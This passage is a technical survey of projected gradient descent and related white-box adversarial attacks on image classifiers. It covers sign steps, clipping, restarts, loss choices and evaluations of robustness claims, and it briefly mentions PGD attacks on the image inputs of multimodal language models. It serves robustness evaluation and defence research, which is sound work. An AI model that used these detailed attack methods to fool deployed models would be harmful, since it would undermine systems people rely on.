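# Projected gradient descent as the standard white-box attack, and its limits on ranking objectives

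## Adversarial examples and the projected gradient step

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a machine-learning model give a wrong or chosen output. The lecture notes *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018) use a photograph of a pig, which a neural network labels an airliner after an attacker adds a pattern too faint for a person to notice. Random noise rarely has this effect, so the attacker has to find a particular direction in which to change the image.

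Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the usual way to find adversarial examples when the attacker can look inside the model. The algorithm starts near the original input and changes it in many small steps, each chosen to push the model towards a mistake. After every step, it pulls the input back if necessary to keep the total change within a fixed limit. Researchers also use PGD to measure how well models withstand attacks. Robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a classifier still gets right after an attack, very often means accuracy after PGD.

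Most of that track record comes from classifiers, which give each input one label. Search engines and recommender systems instead use rankers, which put a set of items in order. A typical ranker computes a score for each item, such as how well a photograph matches a query, and sorts the items from highest score to lowest. An attacker might want to move one photograph into the top ten or scramble the whole order. The scores vary smoothly with the pixels, but the order changes only when two scores cross, and then it changes abruptly. PGD needs a smooth quantity to maximize, so this section covers classifiers first.

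### What the attacker knows and what the attacker may change

An attack is white-box when the attacker can read the model's weights and compute its gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs, or build the attack on another model and hope it carries over. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, includes the attacker's knowledge, goals and capabilities among the headings of its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. White-box access is a generous assumption, but developers testing their own model have it by default, and a defence that holds only while the weights stay secret is fragile.

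During training, a developer holds the data fixed and computes how the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse, changes with each weight. An attacker uses the same backward pass through the network, but holds the weights fixed and computes how the loss changes with each pixel. The result is the input gradient, a list of one number per pixel, written g = ∇ₓL(x, y) for an image x with true label y. A large positive entry means that brightening that pixel a little raises the loss a lot. For classifiers the loss is nearly always cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the true label.

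The L-infinity budget, ε, is the most that any single pixel value may change. Digital images commonly store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets each value move up or down by at most 8 levels. The name comes from the L-infinity norm, or max norm, which measures a change by its largest entry, so every value may change by the full ε at the same time. The allowed images fill a box centred on the original, with sides of length 2ε. Each corner of the box is an image in which every value has moved by the full ε, either up or down.

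Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, justified measuring change this way by noting that an 8-bit image already discards detail finer than 1/255 of the range, so a sensible classifier should not react when every pixel changes by less than that. Budgets used in practice are several times larger, and at that size the box only roughly captures which images look the same to a person. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, chose the box as a natural starting point and called for richer notions of similarity.

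With these pieces the attack becomes an optimisation problem. Write δ for the change to the image. The attacker wants to

maximise L(x + δ, y) over δ, subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i.

An attacker who wants one particular wrong label minimises the loss for that label instead of maximising L; the rest of the method is unchanged. The loss is only a proxy for whether the label flips, since raising L makes a flip more likely but does not guarantee it. For a neural network, the loss also has many local peaks as a function of the pixels, so no formula gives the maximum and the attacker has no practical way to certify that a search has found it.

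### Why the step uses only signs

The problem has an exact answer in one case, when the loss is linear in the pixels. Then L(x + δ) = L(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … , and each pixel contributes its own term, independent of all the others. The term gᵢδᵢ is largest when δᵢ uses the whole allowance in the direction of gᵢ: plus ε if gᵢ is positive, minus ε if it is negative. Doing this for every pixel gives

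δ = ε · sign(g), with gain ε · (|g₁| + |g₂| + …).

The best point is always a corner of the box, and the gain there is ε times the L1 norm of the gradient g, the sum of its absolute values. Cevher (2023), in *Adversarial machine learning and generative adversarial networks*, derives the same result from the definition of a dual norm, under which the L1 norm of g is the largest gain that a change of max norm 1 can produce.

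Under a max-norm budget of ε, a step along the sign of the gradient has at least as large a first-order gain as a step along the gradient itself, even though the gradient is the direction of steepest increase for a fixed Euclidean length. Take three pixels with g = (0.5, −0.1, 0.02). The sign step is ε · (1, −1, 1), and it gains 0.5ε + 0.1ε + 0.02ε = 0.62ε. The gradient step, scaled so that its largest entry equals ε, is ε · (1, −0.2, 0.04), and it gains 0.5ε + 0.02ε + 0.0008ε, or about 0.52ε. Both steps move the first pixel by ε, but the gradient step moves the second by only 0.2ε and the third by only 0.04ε, although the budget lets each pixel move by ε regardless of the others.

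The steepest direction depends on how one measures distance. Under the max norm, it is the sign of the gradient. Under a limit r on the Euclidean length of the change (the L2 norm), a large change to one pixel leaves less room for changes to the others, and the steepest direction is the gradient g itself. A step of length r along g gains about 0.51r, while a step of the same length in the sign direction gains only about 0.36r. *Solver-Integrated Adversarial Attacking and Training of Neural Operators* (2025), on attacks against networks that approximate physics solvers, presents both kinds of step.

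The formula for the gain also shows why small changes can have a large effect. If a linear model has n inputs and its weights have average magnitude m, the sign step raises its output by ε·m·n. With ε and m fixed, the gain grows in proportion to n, and a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 input values. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that this explains adversarial examples in general, because neural networks behave too linearly and linear behaviour in many dimensions is enough to produce them. Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) treats the loss as linear around x and uses the whole budget ε in a single step, x + ε · sign(g).

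### The PGD update, worked by hand

A real loss bends, so the gradient at the original image may be a poor guide at the far corner of the box. PGD takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. The attacker chooses a step size α and a number of steps T, draws a starting point x⁰ uniformly at random inside the box, and repeats

xᵗ⁺¹ = Clip( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xᵗ, y)) ).

The clipping is the "projection" in the name. To project a point onto a set means to replace it with the nearest point of the set. For a box this is easy, because each pixel can look after itself: any pixel that has strayed past a limit returns to that limit, and the others stay where they are. Images impose a second limit, since no stored value lies below 0 or above 255. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, put both limits in one line:

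Clip(z)ᵢ = min( 255, xᵢ + ε, max( 0, xᵢ − ε, zᵢ ) ).

Here x is the original image. If an implementation measured the budget from the latest point instead, the image could drift by another ε at every step. Tao, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix*, check that this formula is exactly the projection onto the overlap of the budget box and the range of valid pixels. Projections for some other norms take much more computation, which is one practical reason the box is popular.

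A two-pixel "image" is enough to see all of this happen. Let the original values be (100, 3), the budget ε = 8 and the step size α = 3. The first pixel may range from 92 to 108. The second may rise to 11 but fall only to 0, since the budget's lower limit of −5 is not a valid value. Write u and v for the changes to the two pixels and suppose that the loss is

L = 3 + 0.1u + 0.1v − 0.05uv.

The last term curves the loss surface. Raising either pixel alone helps the attacker, but raising both eventually hurts. The gradient is (0.1 − 0.05v, 0.1 − 0.05u). Suppose the random start is (101, 1), where the loss is 3.0, the same as at the original image.

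| Step | Pixels before | Gradient | Signs | Pixels after adding 3 × signs | After clipping | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (101, 1) | (0.20, 0.05) | (+, +) | (104, 4) | (104, 4) | 3.3 |
| 2 | (104, 4) | (0.05, −0.10) | (+, −) | (107, 1) | (107, 1) | 4.2 |
| 3 | (107, 1) | (0.20, −0.25) | (+, −) | (110, −2) | (108, 0) | 4.7 |

The first step increases both pixels. The change in the first pixel reverses the sign of the second pixel's gradient, so the second step decreases the second pixel. The third step takes both pixels past their limits, and clipping returns the first to 108, the edge of the budget, and the second to 0, the edge of the valid range. Further steps would push both pixels outwards again and clipping would undo them, so the search stays at this corner of the allowed region.

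FGSM lowers this loss instead of raising it. At the original image the gradient is (0.1, 0.1), so a single full-budget step goes to (108, 11), where the loss is 1.4, down from 3.0. Small steps from the original image also fail. The first goes to (103, 6), where both signs of the gradient flip, so the second returns to (100, 3) and the cycle repeats. The example is contrived to make this happen, but it shows why a random start is useful.

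It also shows that a random start does not guarantee finding the highest loss. From (99, 6), the same three steps lead to (92, 11), where the loss is 6.2, the highest in the box. The run in the table stopped at a lower peak, where the loss is 4.7, and its gradients gave no sign that a higher peak existed. Attackers therefore commonly use restarts, running the attack again from other random points and keeping the best result.

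The attack is called projected gradient descent (PGD) even though it increases the loss. Mądry and colleagues describe it as descent on the negative loss, which is equivalent. Cevher objects to the name altogether, because the projected gradient method in optimisation adds the gradient itself, while the attack people call PGD takes several steps of the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) with clipping.

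### From FGSM to PGD

When Goodfellow and colleagues introduced FGSM, attackers found adversarial examples with L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser that needs many passes through the network for each image. FGSM needs one backward pass. With ε = 0.25 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, it gave a simple softmax classifier a 99.9 percent error rate on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. A stronger maxout network misclassified 89.4 percent of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6 percent in its wrong answers. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, ε = 0.1 gave 87.15 percent error. In logistic regression, the loss depends on the pixels only through a weighted sum, so the sign step is the worst change in the box. It raised the model's error in distinguishing 3s and 7s from 1.6 percent to 99 percent.

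Goodfellow and colleagues designed FGSM to be fast because they wanted to train on adversarial examples and needed millions of them. Training on FGSM examples cut the maxout network's error under FGSM from 89.4 to 17.9 percent, which seemed at the time like a first step towards a defence.

Two years later Kurakin and colleagues applied the fast step repeatedly, clipping after each step. They called this the basic iterative method; later papers also call it iterated FGSM, I-FGSM or BIM. It starts from the original image, with no randomness, and changes each pixel by 1 level out of 255 per step. The number of steps was the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which gives ten steps for a budget of 8. This rule was a heuristic, chosen to let the image reach the edge of the box while keeping computation manageable. They compared methods on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, using the Inception v3 classifier.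 FGSM halved top-1 accuracy even at the smallest budget, 2 levels, but did almost no further damage as the budget grew to 32. The iterative method reduced accuracy more at every budget below 48 and distorted the images less visibly.

They then printed the altered images and photographed the prints with a phone. Many still fooled the classifier, which suggests that the attack needs little precision. The FGSM results have a flat stretch where a bigger budget did not help, because FGSM goes all the way to a corner chosen from the gradient at the centre.

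In 2017, Mądry and colleagues added the random start and, more importantly, framed robust training as one nested problem, in which the weights are chosen to minimise the average of the worst loss an attacker can reach inside the box. Training is the outer minimisation and attacking is the inner maximisation, which PGD solves better than FGSM. From this they argued that PGD comes close to the best any attacker can do with gradients alone, a claim that has both supporting evidence and critics.

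The case against stopping at one step is much easier to make and comes from the same experiments. Using CIFAR-10 and a budget of 8 levels, Mądry and colleagues trained a wide network in three ways and attacked each version twice.

| Training of the wide network | Accuracy with no attack | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| On FGSM examples | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
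| On PGD examples | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

In the middle row, the network looks almost perfect under FGSM, with higher accuracy on attacked images than on clean ones, but PGD reduces its accuracy to zero. The network had adapted only to the narrow set of images that a single step can produce, and it remained vulnerable to adversarial examples elsewhere in the box. Anyone who had evaluated that defence with FGSM alone would have reported a success. The 2018 lecture notes discourage using FGSM for either attack or defence, and *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), a recent study of PGD's behaviour, still describes the history as a fast one-step attack that understated the danger, followed by an iterated attack that replaced it.

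The names iterated FGSM and PGD overlap in practice, so the details of each paper are worth checking. In much of the later literature, iterated FGSM uses a step size of exactly ε/T, so its T steps can never leave the budget and don't need to be clipped to it. PGD usually has a random start and a freely chosen step size, and it does need that clipping. A related group of attacks averages the gradient over past steps before taking its sign. According to *The Power of Decaying Steps* (2026), the best known of these, MI-FGSM, won both the targeted and the untargeted attack competitions at the NIPS machine-learning conference in 2017. It is mainly used to make attacks transfer to models whose weights the attacker cannot read.

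### Why signed steps also beat raw gradients on curved losses

The derivation of the sign step assumes a linear loss. On a curved loss, it justifies a single short step, but not obviously anything more. Networks are far from linear over the distances that matter. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traced networks along straight lines through the input space and found more non-linearity in the FGSM direction than in random directions. This finding casts doubt on the idea that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear, and it means that the success of signed steps needs some further explanation.

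Weigand, Roith and Burger (2024) proved in *Adversarial flows* that, for some sequence of step sizes shrinking to zero, iterated FGSM approaches a curve that raises the loss as fast as possible when each pixel's rate of change is capped. In this limit, signed steps therefore follow steepest ascent under the max norm on curved losses too. Steepest ascent does not always reach the highest loss, however, as the two-pixel example showed.

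Optimisation theory does not settle the choice between signed and raw steps either. For a loss with bounded curvature and no perturbation budget, one well-chosen step gains at least N²/(2C), where N is the size of the gradient g and C is the largest curvature, both measured in the norm that matches the type of step. For signed steps, N is the sum of the absolute entries of g. For raw steps, it is the Euclidean length, which is never larger. This favours signed steps, but C is also never smaller for them, which counts against them. *The Geometry of Sign Gradient Descent* (2020) identifies N and C as the quantities that determine which type of step does better, so the answer depends on the function.

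Cevher points out that a long enough raw gradient step becomes an FGSM step after clipping. With g = (0.5, −0.1, 0.02), any step size above 50ε sends all three pixels past their limits, and clipping then returns exactly ε · (1, −1, 1). Raw steps with clipping can therefore reach the same corners as signed steps, but some difference between the two remains even over many steps. In *WITCHcraft* (2019), Chiang, Geiping and colleagues wrote that the superiority of signed gradients "has puzzled the robustness community since its discovery", and suggested that the jumpiness of signed steps might help the search escape flat spots.

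In *Rethinking PGD Attack*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023) attacked an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network for seven steps with a budget of 8/255, tuning the step size separately for each method. Signed PGD was slightly stronger, leaving 43.19 percent robust accuracy against 44.54 percent for raw-gradient PGD. Signed steps moved 86.9 percent of the pixels to the edge of the budget. Raw steps moved only 59.1 percent there, and many of the other pixels ended with perturbations near zero. As in the three-pixel example, raw steps are too small at pixels with small gradients to use the full budget.

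The paper's explanation is that signed steps move the image farther and that larger moves bring larger gains. Its theorem is weaker than that. For a network with one hidden layer, it gives an upper bound on the gain from a step, and this bound rises with the distance moved. A higher bound allows a larger gain but doesn't guarantee one. The step-by-step results also complicate the explanation. After one step, the raw-gradient attack was well ahead, with robust accuracy at 58.74 percent against 65.51 percent for the signed attack. This may be partly because the raw-gradient attack started from the original image and the signed attack from a random point. The two were level at the third step, and the signed attack was stronger only after that.

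Yang and colleagues then changed when the raw attack clips. Ordinary PGD clips the accumulated perturbation after every step, which discards how far each pixel would have moved past the limit. Their variant, raw gradient descent (RGD), keeps an unclipped total, clips a copy to compute each gradient, and clips the total itself only at the end. On the same network, RGD left 42.88 percent accuracy, slightly better for the attacker than signed PGD, though only 70.6 percent of its pixels were at the edge of the allowed range. Across 19 combinations of model, dataset and budget, RGD beat signed PGD in 17 and tied in two, by at most 1.15 points and usually by less than half a point. Raw PGD without this change beat signed PGD in four of the 19. The advantage of signed gradients therefore seems to be over one particular way of using raw gradients, in which clipping discards the magnitude information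 that taking the sign would discard anyway.

Another possible explanation is that a gradient's signs are more reliable than its size, so a signed step loses little even if the size varies wildly from point to point. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) compared image classifiers trained by reinforcement learning with ones trained by ordinary supervised learning. The reinforcement-learned classifiers resisted L2 attacks, which use the full gradient vector, much better, but under signed L-infinity PGD the gap never exceeded 4 percentage points. This result fits the explanation, but the two attacks also differ in the shape of the perturbation budget, so the comparison cannot show which difference is responsible.

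Using only the sign of the gradient has drawbacks that the optimisation literature takes seriously. *Adaptive Perturbation for Adversarial Attack* (2021) counts only eight directions that a signed step can take with two pixels, and the best direction is usually not among them. Tao and colleagues show that a signed step equals a raw step in which each pixel has its own step size, α divided by the absolute value of that pixel's gradient. In the three-pixel example, the pixel with the smallest gradient gets a step size 25 times that of the pixel with the largest. A signed step also keeps its full length however flat the loss becomes, so it can overshoot near a peak, and signed updates can fail to converge even on some simple convex problems. In 2025 Tao and colleagues were still asking why attacks use signs almost exclusively when the rest of optimisation mostly does not. The textbook *Trustworthy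 Machine Learning* (2023) says that signed and raw steps both work, and that people choose between them by trial.

The clearest reason for using signed steps is that they make "the choice of the step size simpler", as Mądry and colleagues noted in passing. A signed step of size α changes each pixel by α, in the same units as the budget, unless that pixel's gradient is exactly zero. The size of a raw step depends on the size of the gradient, which can be tiny and differs between networks. When Yang and colleagues tuned both kinds of attack, they tried step sizes from 0.2ε to 2ε for signed PGD but had to search from 1 to at least 30,000 for the raw versions.

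## The claim that PGD is the strongest first-order attack

Two arguments support using PGD as the default attack. The practical one, which nobody disputes, is that PGD is simple, needs little compute and usually works. The theoretical one, from Mądry and colleagues, is that PGD comes close to the best result any first-order attack can reach. A first-order attack uses only the value of the loss and its gradient with respect to the input. If they are right, a model that withstands PGD needs no further testing against first-order attacks.

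### Practical reasons for the choice

In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) called PGD the most popular white-box attack because it takes little computation and performs well in many cases. Each step needs one forward pass through the network for the loss and one backward pass for the gradient. Projecting onto the box adds almost no computation, and under a Euclidean budget projection only shrinks a change that is too long to the allowed length.

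The same loop also serves for training. In symbols, the nested problem that Mądry and colleagues posed is

minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where θ stands for the network's weights and S for the set of allowed changes, here the box. For each batch of images, PGD searches for the inner maximum, and the training algorithm then updates the weights on the altered images as if they were ordinary data. Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, justifies ignoring the fact that the best δ itself depends on the weights: the gradient of the maximum with respect to θ is just the ordinary gradient, taken at the maximising δ. The theorem assumes a continuously differentiable loss and an exact maximiser. A network with ReLU units, whose slope jumps at zero, violates the first assumption, and a few steps of PGD violate the second. Mądry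 and colleagues admitted both points and relied on the observation that the adversarial loss fell steadily during training anyway.

An attack's running time matters most in training, because the attack runs on every image in every pass over the data. With the seven PGD steps they used on CIFAR-10, each weight update takes eight forward and backward passes instead of the one in ordinary training. Stronger attacks quickly make training impractically slow. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Gradient-based Attacks with Symbolic Intervals*, built an attack that beat PGD on several MNIST networks and then tried to train with it. A small network took about 15.5 hours to reach 80 percent robust accuracy, 47 times as long as with PGD.

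Public target models also helped. MadryLab's *mnist challenge* (2017) and *cifar10 challenge* (2017) each offered an adversarially trained network, a fixed perturbation budget and a fixed submission format. The lab kept the weights secret for a few months, then released them and ranked white-box attacks on a leaderboard that began with its own PGD results. The MNIST challenge took submissions until May 2022, so for nearly five years people could compare new attacks with PGD on the same network.

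### The argument and its evidence

If the inner maximum of the min-max objective is small for some image, then no change in S fools the network on that image, whatever method the attacker uses. But PGD only finds some point in the box, so the loss it reaches is a lower bound on the inner maximum. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* that a search that stops short of the maximum makes a model look more robust than it is. Mądry and colleagues tried to close this gap for one class of attackers with the following argument.

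1. PGD runs from many random starting points in the box reach nearly the same loss.
2. Every other first-order attack has the same information to work with.
3. So no other first-order attack should find a much higher loss.
4. So a network that withstands PGD withstands all first-order attacks.

The evidence for the opening step is an experiment with restarts. Madry et al. took five test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and ran PGD on each image from 100,000 uniformly random points in the box until the loss levelled off. They did this on an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one. In every case the final losses formed a tight cluster with no outliers, and the clusters for the adversarially trained networks had much lower losses.

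The runs did not all end at the same peak. The distances between end points were about what one would expect for two random points in the box, and the angles between them were close to 90 degrees, as is typical of unrelated directions in thousands of dimensions. A CIFAR-10 box has 3,072 dimensions, and the directions from its centre to two random corners are usually within a degree or two of perpendicular. Along the straight line between two end points, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above the loss at a random point. The box therefore seems to contain a great many separate peaks of similar height. Mądry and colleagues compared this to the folklore that a network's training loss has many different minima of about the same value.

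They then compared their first-order attacker with the attacker of modern cryptography, who is limited to polynomial-time computation. The analogy would let researchers state a guarantee against a whole class of attackers instead of a list of known attacks, but it is rather loose. Cryptographers limit how much the attacker can compute but not the method, and they usually support a scheme by proving that breaking it would solve a problem that people have long failed to solve. "First-order" instead limits which information the attacker uses. A white-box attacker has the weights and could use them in other ways, so this limit describes common practice and has no proof to support it. Mądry and colleagues more or less conceded this when they called the class universal "in some sense" for the current practice of deep learning, reasoning that nearly everyone in the field optimises with first-order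 methods.

Mądry and colleagues hedged in other ways that are easy to miss in later retellings. They called PGD the "ultimate" first-order adversary, with the quotation marks in the original. They wrote "we conjecture" when claiming that no gradient-based attacker will find significantly better maxima. They also noted that their exploration could not rule out isolated maxima with much larger values, though such maxima seemed hard to find with first-order methods. In the preprint's abstract they promise a guarantee against "any adversary", but in the abstract of the version published at ICLR they promise one against "a well-defined class of adversaries".

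### What agreement among restarts can and cannot rule out

Random restarts only find a peak if a reasonable share of starting points lead to it. If one starting point in 100,000 led to a much higher peak, 100,000 runs would miss it about 37 percent of the time. That share is not especially small in 784 dimensions. A box half as wide as the MNIST box in each of the 784 pixels fills only 1/2⁷⁸⁴ of its volume, or about one part in 10²³⁶. The restart experiment is therefore good evidence that signed steps from uniformly random points rarely reach anything much higher, but weak evidence about an attack that picks its starting points in some other way.

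Wang and colleagues tested this. Their attack first pushes a small region of inputs through the network, layer by layer, and computes two parallel linear functions that are guaranteed to bound the output. For example, if the output for x between 0 and 1 provably lies between 2x and 2x + 3, the slope is 2. The attack follows this slope, which describes the region rather than a single point, until it reaches a promising place, and then runs ordinary PGD from there. They repeated the original experiment on two MNIST images with 100,000 random starts. PGD alone found no adversarial examples, and its losses clustered between 0 and 1, as they had in the original experiment. When the region-based search ran first, the same number of starts produced more than 50,000 adversarial examples, many with much larger losses.

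This shows that PGD runs can reach similar losses and all miss higher maxima. It does not show how often this happens, because Wang and colleagues chose the two images from those on which PGD had failed and their own attack had succeeded. It is also debatable whether their attack is first-order. Wang and colleagues say it is, but its slopes come from bounds on the network's output, not from the gradient of the loss at a point. A defender of the original conjecture could reasonably object that the attack uses extra information. Even so, clustered losses don't imply that there are no better maxima, since PGD itself reached the higher ones when it started from a better point.

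Random starting points also vary less than their pixels suggest. *Diversity Can Be Transferred* (Tashiro, Song and Ermon, 2020) measured how much the network's logits, the raw scores it computes for each class, differ between starting points. For uniformly random starts in the CIFAR-10 box, the average distance between two sets of logits was 0.38. Taking two signed gradient steps to push the logits in a random direction, chosen anew for each restart, raised the average distance to 6.41. Starting PGD from these points lowered the robust accuracy of Mądry's CIFAR-10 network by about 1.6 points with the same amount of computation. So the 100,000 starts were well spread out in pixels but produced nearly the same outputs. I expect this made the final losses agree more than the number of restarts suggests, though the paper did not test this directly.

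### Whether other first-order attacks have the same information

Two attackers at the same image get the same gradient if they use the same loss, but each can choose a different loss. A ten-class network has ten logits, each with its own gradient with respect to the pixels, and the gradient of the loss is a weighted sum of these ten. Cross-entropy weights the gradient of each wrong class by the probability that the network gives it. The margin loss, the highest wrong logit minus the correct one, uses only two of the ten gradients and has the advantage of being positive exactly when the classifier is wrong.

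Gowal and colleagues showed that the choice matters even for a linear classifier, which has no curvature. In their example, the input is a single value that the attacker may change by any δ between −1 and 1, and class 0 is correct. The logit of class 1 minus that of class 0 is 0.8δ − 1, and the logit of class 2 minus that of class 0 is −1.2δ − 1. The margin loss is the larger of the two. At δ = 1 it is −0.2 and the classifier is right, while at δ = −1 it is 0.2 and the classifier is wrong. A PGD run that starts at a positive δ climbs to 1 and stays there, so half of all random starts fail. With two random starts, the attack succeeds 75 percent of the time.

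Their alternative, MultiTargeted, runs once for each wrong class, maximising that class's logit minus the correct one. Each of these differences is linear, so a run can't go in the wrong direction, and two runs always succeed. Gowal and colleagues proved that for a linear classifier and any convex budget, one run per wrong class is enough to find the best attack. PGD on the margin loss or on cross-entropy has no such guarantee. In a million random linear classifiers with three classes, ordinary PGD with two restarts succeeded on 96.16 percent of the inputs that had an adversarial example, and on 92.39 percent of those where only one wrong class was within reach. They also constructed cases in which ordinary PGD does better, and their proof doesn't carry over to deep networks.

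No loss gives the strongest attack on every real network. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) compared three losses and found the margin loss the most reliable on average, but sometimes worse than cross-entropy. Switching losses partway through a run lowered robust accuracy further, by 1 to 1.4 points on average for the pairs that included cross-entropy.

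Croce and Hein attacked one published CIFAR-10 defence with Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. The defence's robust accuracy was 69.62 percent when the attack used cross-entropy, but 29.73 percent when it used a rescaled margin loss with one run for each of nine target classes. Both attacks are first-order, so this network's robustness to PGD with cross-entropy did not imply robustness to every first-order attack. Gradient masking usually causes such gaps: the model's gradients vanish or point in unhelpful directions, but the adversarial examples still exist.

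### Mądry's CIFAR-10 network under later attacks

The fairest test of the conjecture is on a network trained with PGD, the kind it was made for. Mądry and colleagues reported 45.8 percent robust accuracy in their paper. The lab reports 47.04 percent for the network it released publicly, which later attackers all used.

| Attack on the released network | Year | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 20 steps, one run (MadryLab) | 2017 | 47.04% |
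| PGD, 20 steps, ten restarts | 2018 | 45.21% |
| Distributionally Adversarial Attack | 2018 | 44.71% |
| Tuned PGD, 1,000 steps, 180 restarts (Gowal and colleagues) | 2019 | 44.51% |
| MultiTargeted, same computation (Gowal and colleagues) | 2019 | 44.03% |
| PGD from varied logits, 150 steps, 20 restarts (Tashiro and colleagues) | 2020 | 44.00% |
| AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks (Croce and Hein) | 2020 | 44.04% |

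The lab's figure is about 3 points above the lowest one, a difference of 304 of the 10,000 test images. Tuned PGD with far more computation accounts for 2.5 of those points, and new losses and starting points account for the last half point. Mądry and colleagues were too optimistic when they wrote in the 2017 paper that other settings did not lower the accuracy significantly, since ten restarts alone lowered it by 1.8 points. Their broader conjecture held up better, since several groups spent three years trying to beat PGD on this network and their best results were within about half a point of a well-tuned PGD run.

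Robust accuracy also fell on the MNIST network, from 89.62 percent under MadryLab's own PGD with 50 restarts to 88.00 percent on the lab's leaderboard by August 2021. Gowal and colleagues got 88.21 percent with tuned PGD, lower than the 88.42 percent Wang and colleagues reached with their region-based search. Square Attack, also on the leaderboard, changes square patches of the image at random, keeps the changes that help, and never computes a gradient. When Croce and Hein ran it on this network, robust accuracy was 88.56 percent, against 90.57 percent under both of their Auto-PGD variants. Mądry and colleagues had expected an attacker without gradients to be weaker than one with them.

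Whether the claim is true depends on what "PGD" means. If it means the recipe that most papers copied, with signed steps, cross-entropy and a fixed step size of about a tenth of the budget, the claim is wrong. Gowal and colleagues found those settings suboptimal on every dataset and model that they tested over a year. If PGD means any loop of projected gradient steps, with whatever loss, optimiser and starting points work best, the claim is nearly true by definition, because MultiTargeted and the varied starts of Tashiro and colleagues belong to the same family. The more interesting version of the claim uses a definition between these two, and the evidence from adversarially trained networks supports it fairly well. However, making it true takes a lot of computation. Tuned PGD used 180,000 gradient computations per image, while PGD from varied logits used 3,000 and still did slightly better.

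### Why the argument depends on the shape of the budget

All of the restart experiments used the box. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) studied an L1 budget, which limits the sum of the absolute changes to all pixels. PGD takes the steepest step for whichever norm defines the budget. For the three-pixel gradient (0.5, −0.1, 0.02), the steepest L1 step of length 1 is (1, 0, 0), because changing the first pixel raises the loss most per unit of change.

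In the L∞ box, the steepest step moves every pixel at once, but L1 PGD changes only one value per step. A 40-step attack can therefore change at most 40 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image. Some steps do nothing, because a value that has already reached the end of its valid range may still have the largest gradient. Tramèr and Boneh's SLIDE attack instead moves a chosen percentage of the values, those with the largest gradients, all by the same amount, and skips values that have no room left to move. At one percent, that is about 31 values per step. SLIDE uses the same gradients as L1 PGD and does better, which makes it a counterexample to the idea that PGD gets the most out of first-order information.

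The difficulty carries over to training. *Mind the box* (2021) trained CIFAR-10 classifiers on a 10-step SLIDE attack that updated one percent of the values at a time. Robustness collapsed partway through because the networks had learned to resist only changes of that sparsity. Raising the share to five percent prevented the collapse, but robust accuracy reached only about 50 percent. Training with an attack that adapts the share to each image reached 59.7 percent. *Sparse-PGD* (2024) reports that models trained on a PGD variant for L0 budgets, which limit how many pixels may change but not by how much, also do poorly against stronger sparse attacks.

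Mądry and colleagues ran into a related problem in their own paper when they used PGD with a Euclidean budget to attack their MNIST network, which was trained against attacks within the box. PGD found almost no adversarial examples, even at a budget of 4.5, which allows changes large enough to alter the digit a person would see. An attack that uses no gradients showed that the network was much more fragile. They suspected that the network had learned to ignore pixel values below a threshold, which leaves PGD with no gradient to follow.

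### PGD in evaluations of 2025 and 2026

PGD is still the first attack people try on a new kind of model. In *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025) used untargeted PGD on the images given to two models that answer questions about pictures, LLaVA-1.5-13B and Llama 3.2 Vision. Llama started with lower accuracy but lost less of it under attack, especially at larger perturbation budgets. It is hard to tell from a single attack whether Llama is more robust or its gradients are harder for PGD to use.

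PGD alone is no longer the standard test for image classifiers presented as robust. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence, and two of its four attacks are PGD variants. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, lists each model's accuracy under AutoAttack beside the lowest accuracy that anyone has demonstrated for it.

Even an ensemble of attacks can miss adversarial examples. Tramèr, Carlini, Mądry and a colleague (2020) broke thirteen published defences, most of which had already faced attacks designed for them, and found that no single strategy would have been enough for all thirteen. On RobustBench, as of April 2026, one classifier built around a differential equation has a robust accuracy of 71.28 percent under AutoAttack. Adversarial examples made on the network it was built from reduce that to 64.20 percent, the lowest known figure.

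## Step size, iteration count and restarts

After fixing the budget ε and the loss, an attacker still has to choose the step size α, the iteration count T and the number of restarts. More iterations let a run move farther and adjust its direction more often as the gradient changes, and more restarts give the attack more chances to reach a higher local maximum of the loss. Each step needs one gradient, so 1,000 gradients per image allow one run of 1,000 steps, ten runs of 100 or fifty runs of 20.

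A poor choice of step size, iteration count or restarts makes the model look more robust than it is, and readers can't spot the mistake from the accuracy figure alone. One kind of poor choice is easy to catch with arithmetic before running the attack.

### How far a run can travel

Clipping can only shorten a signed step, so after T steps no pixel can be farther than T·α from where it started. If the run starts at the original image, every face of the box is ε away. A random start may place a pixel at one face when its best value lies on the opposite face, 2ε away. So the run can reach every point of the box only if

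T·α ≥ ε, starting from the original image, or

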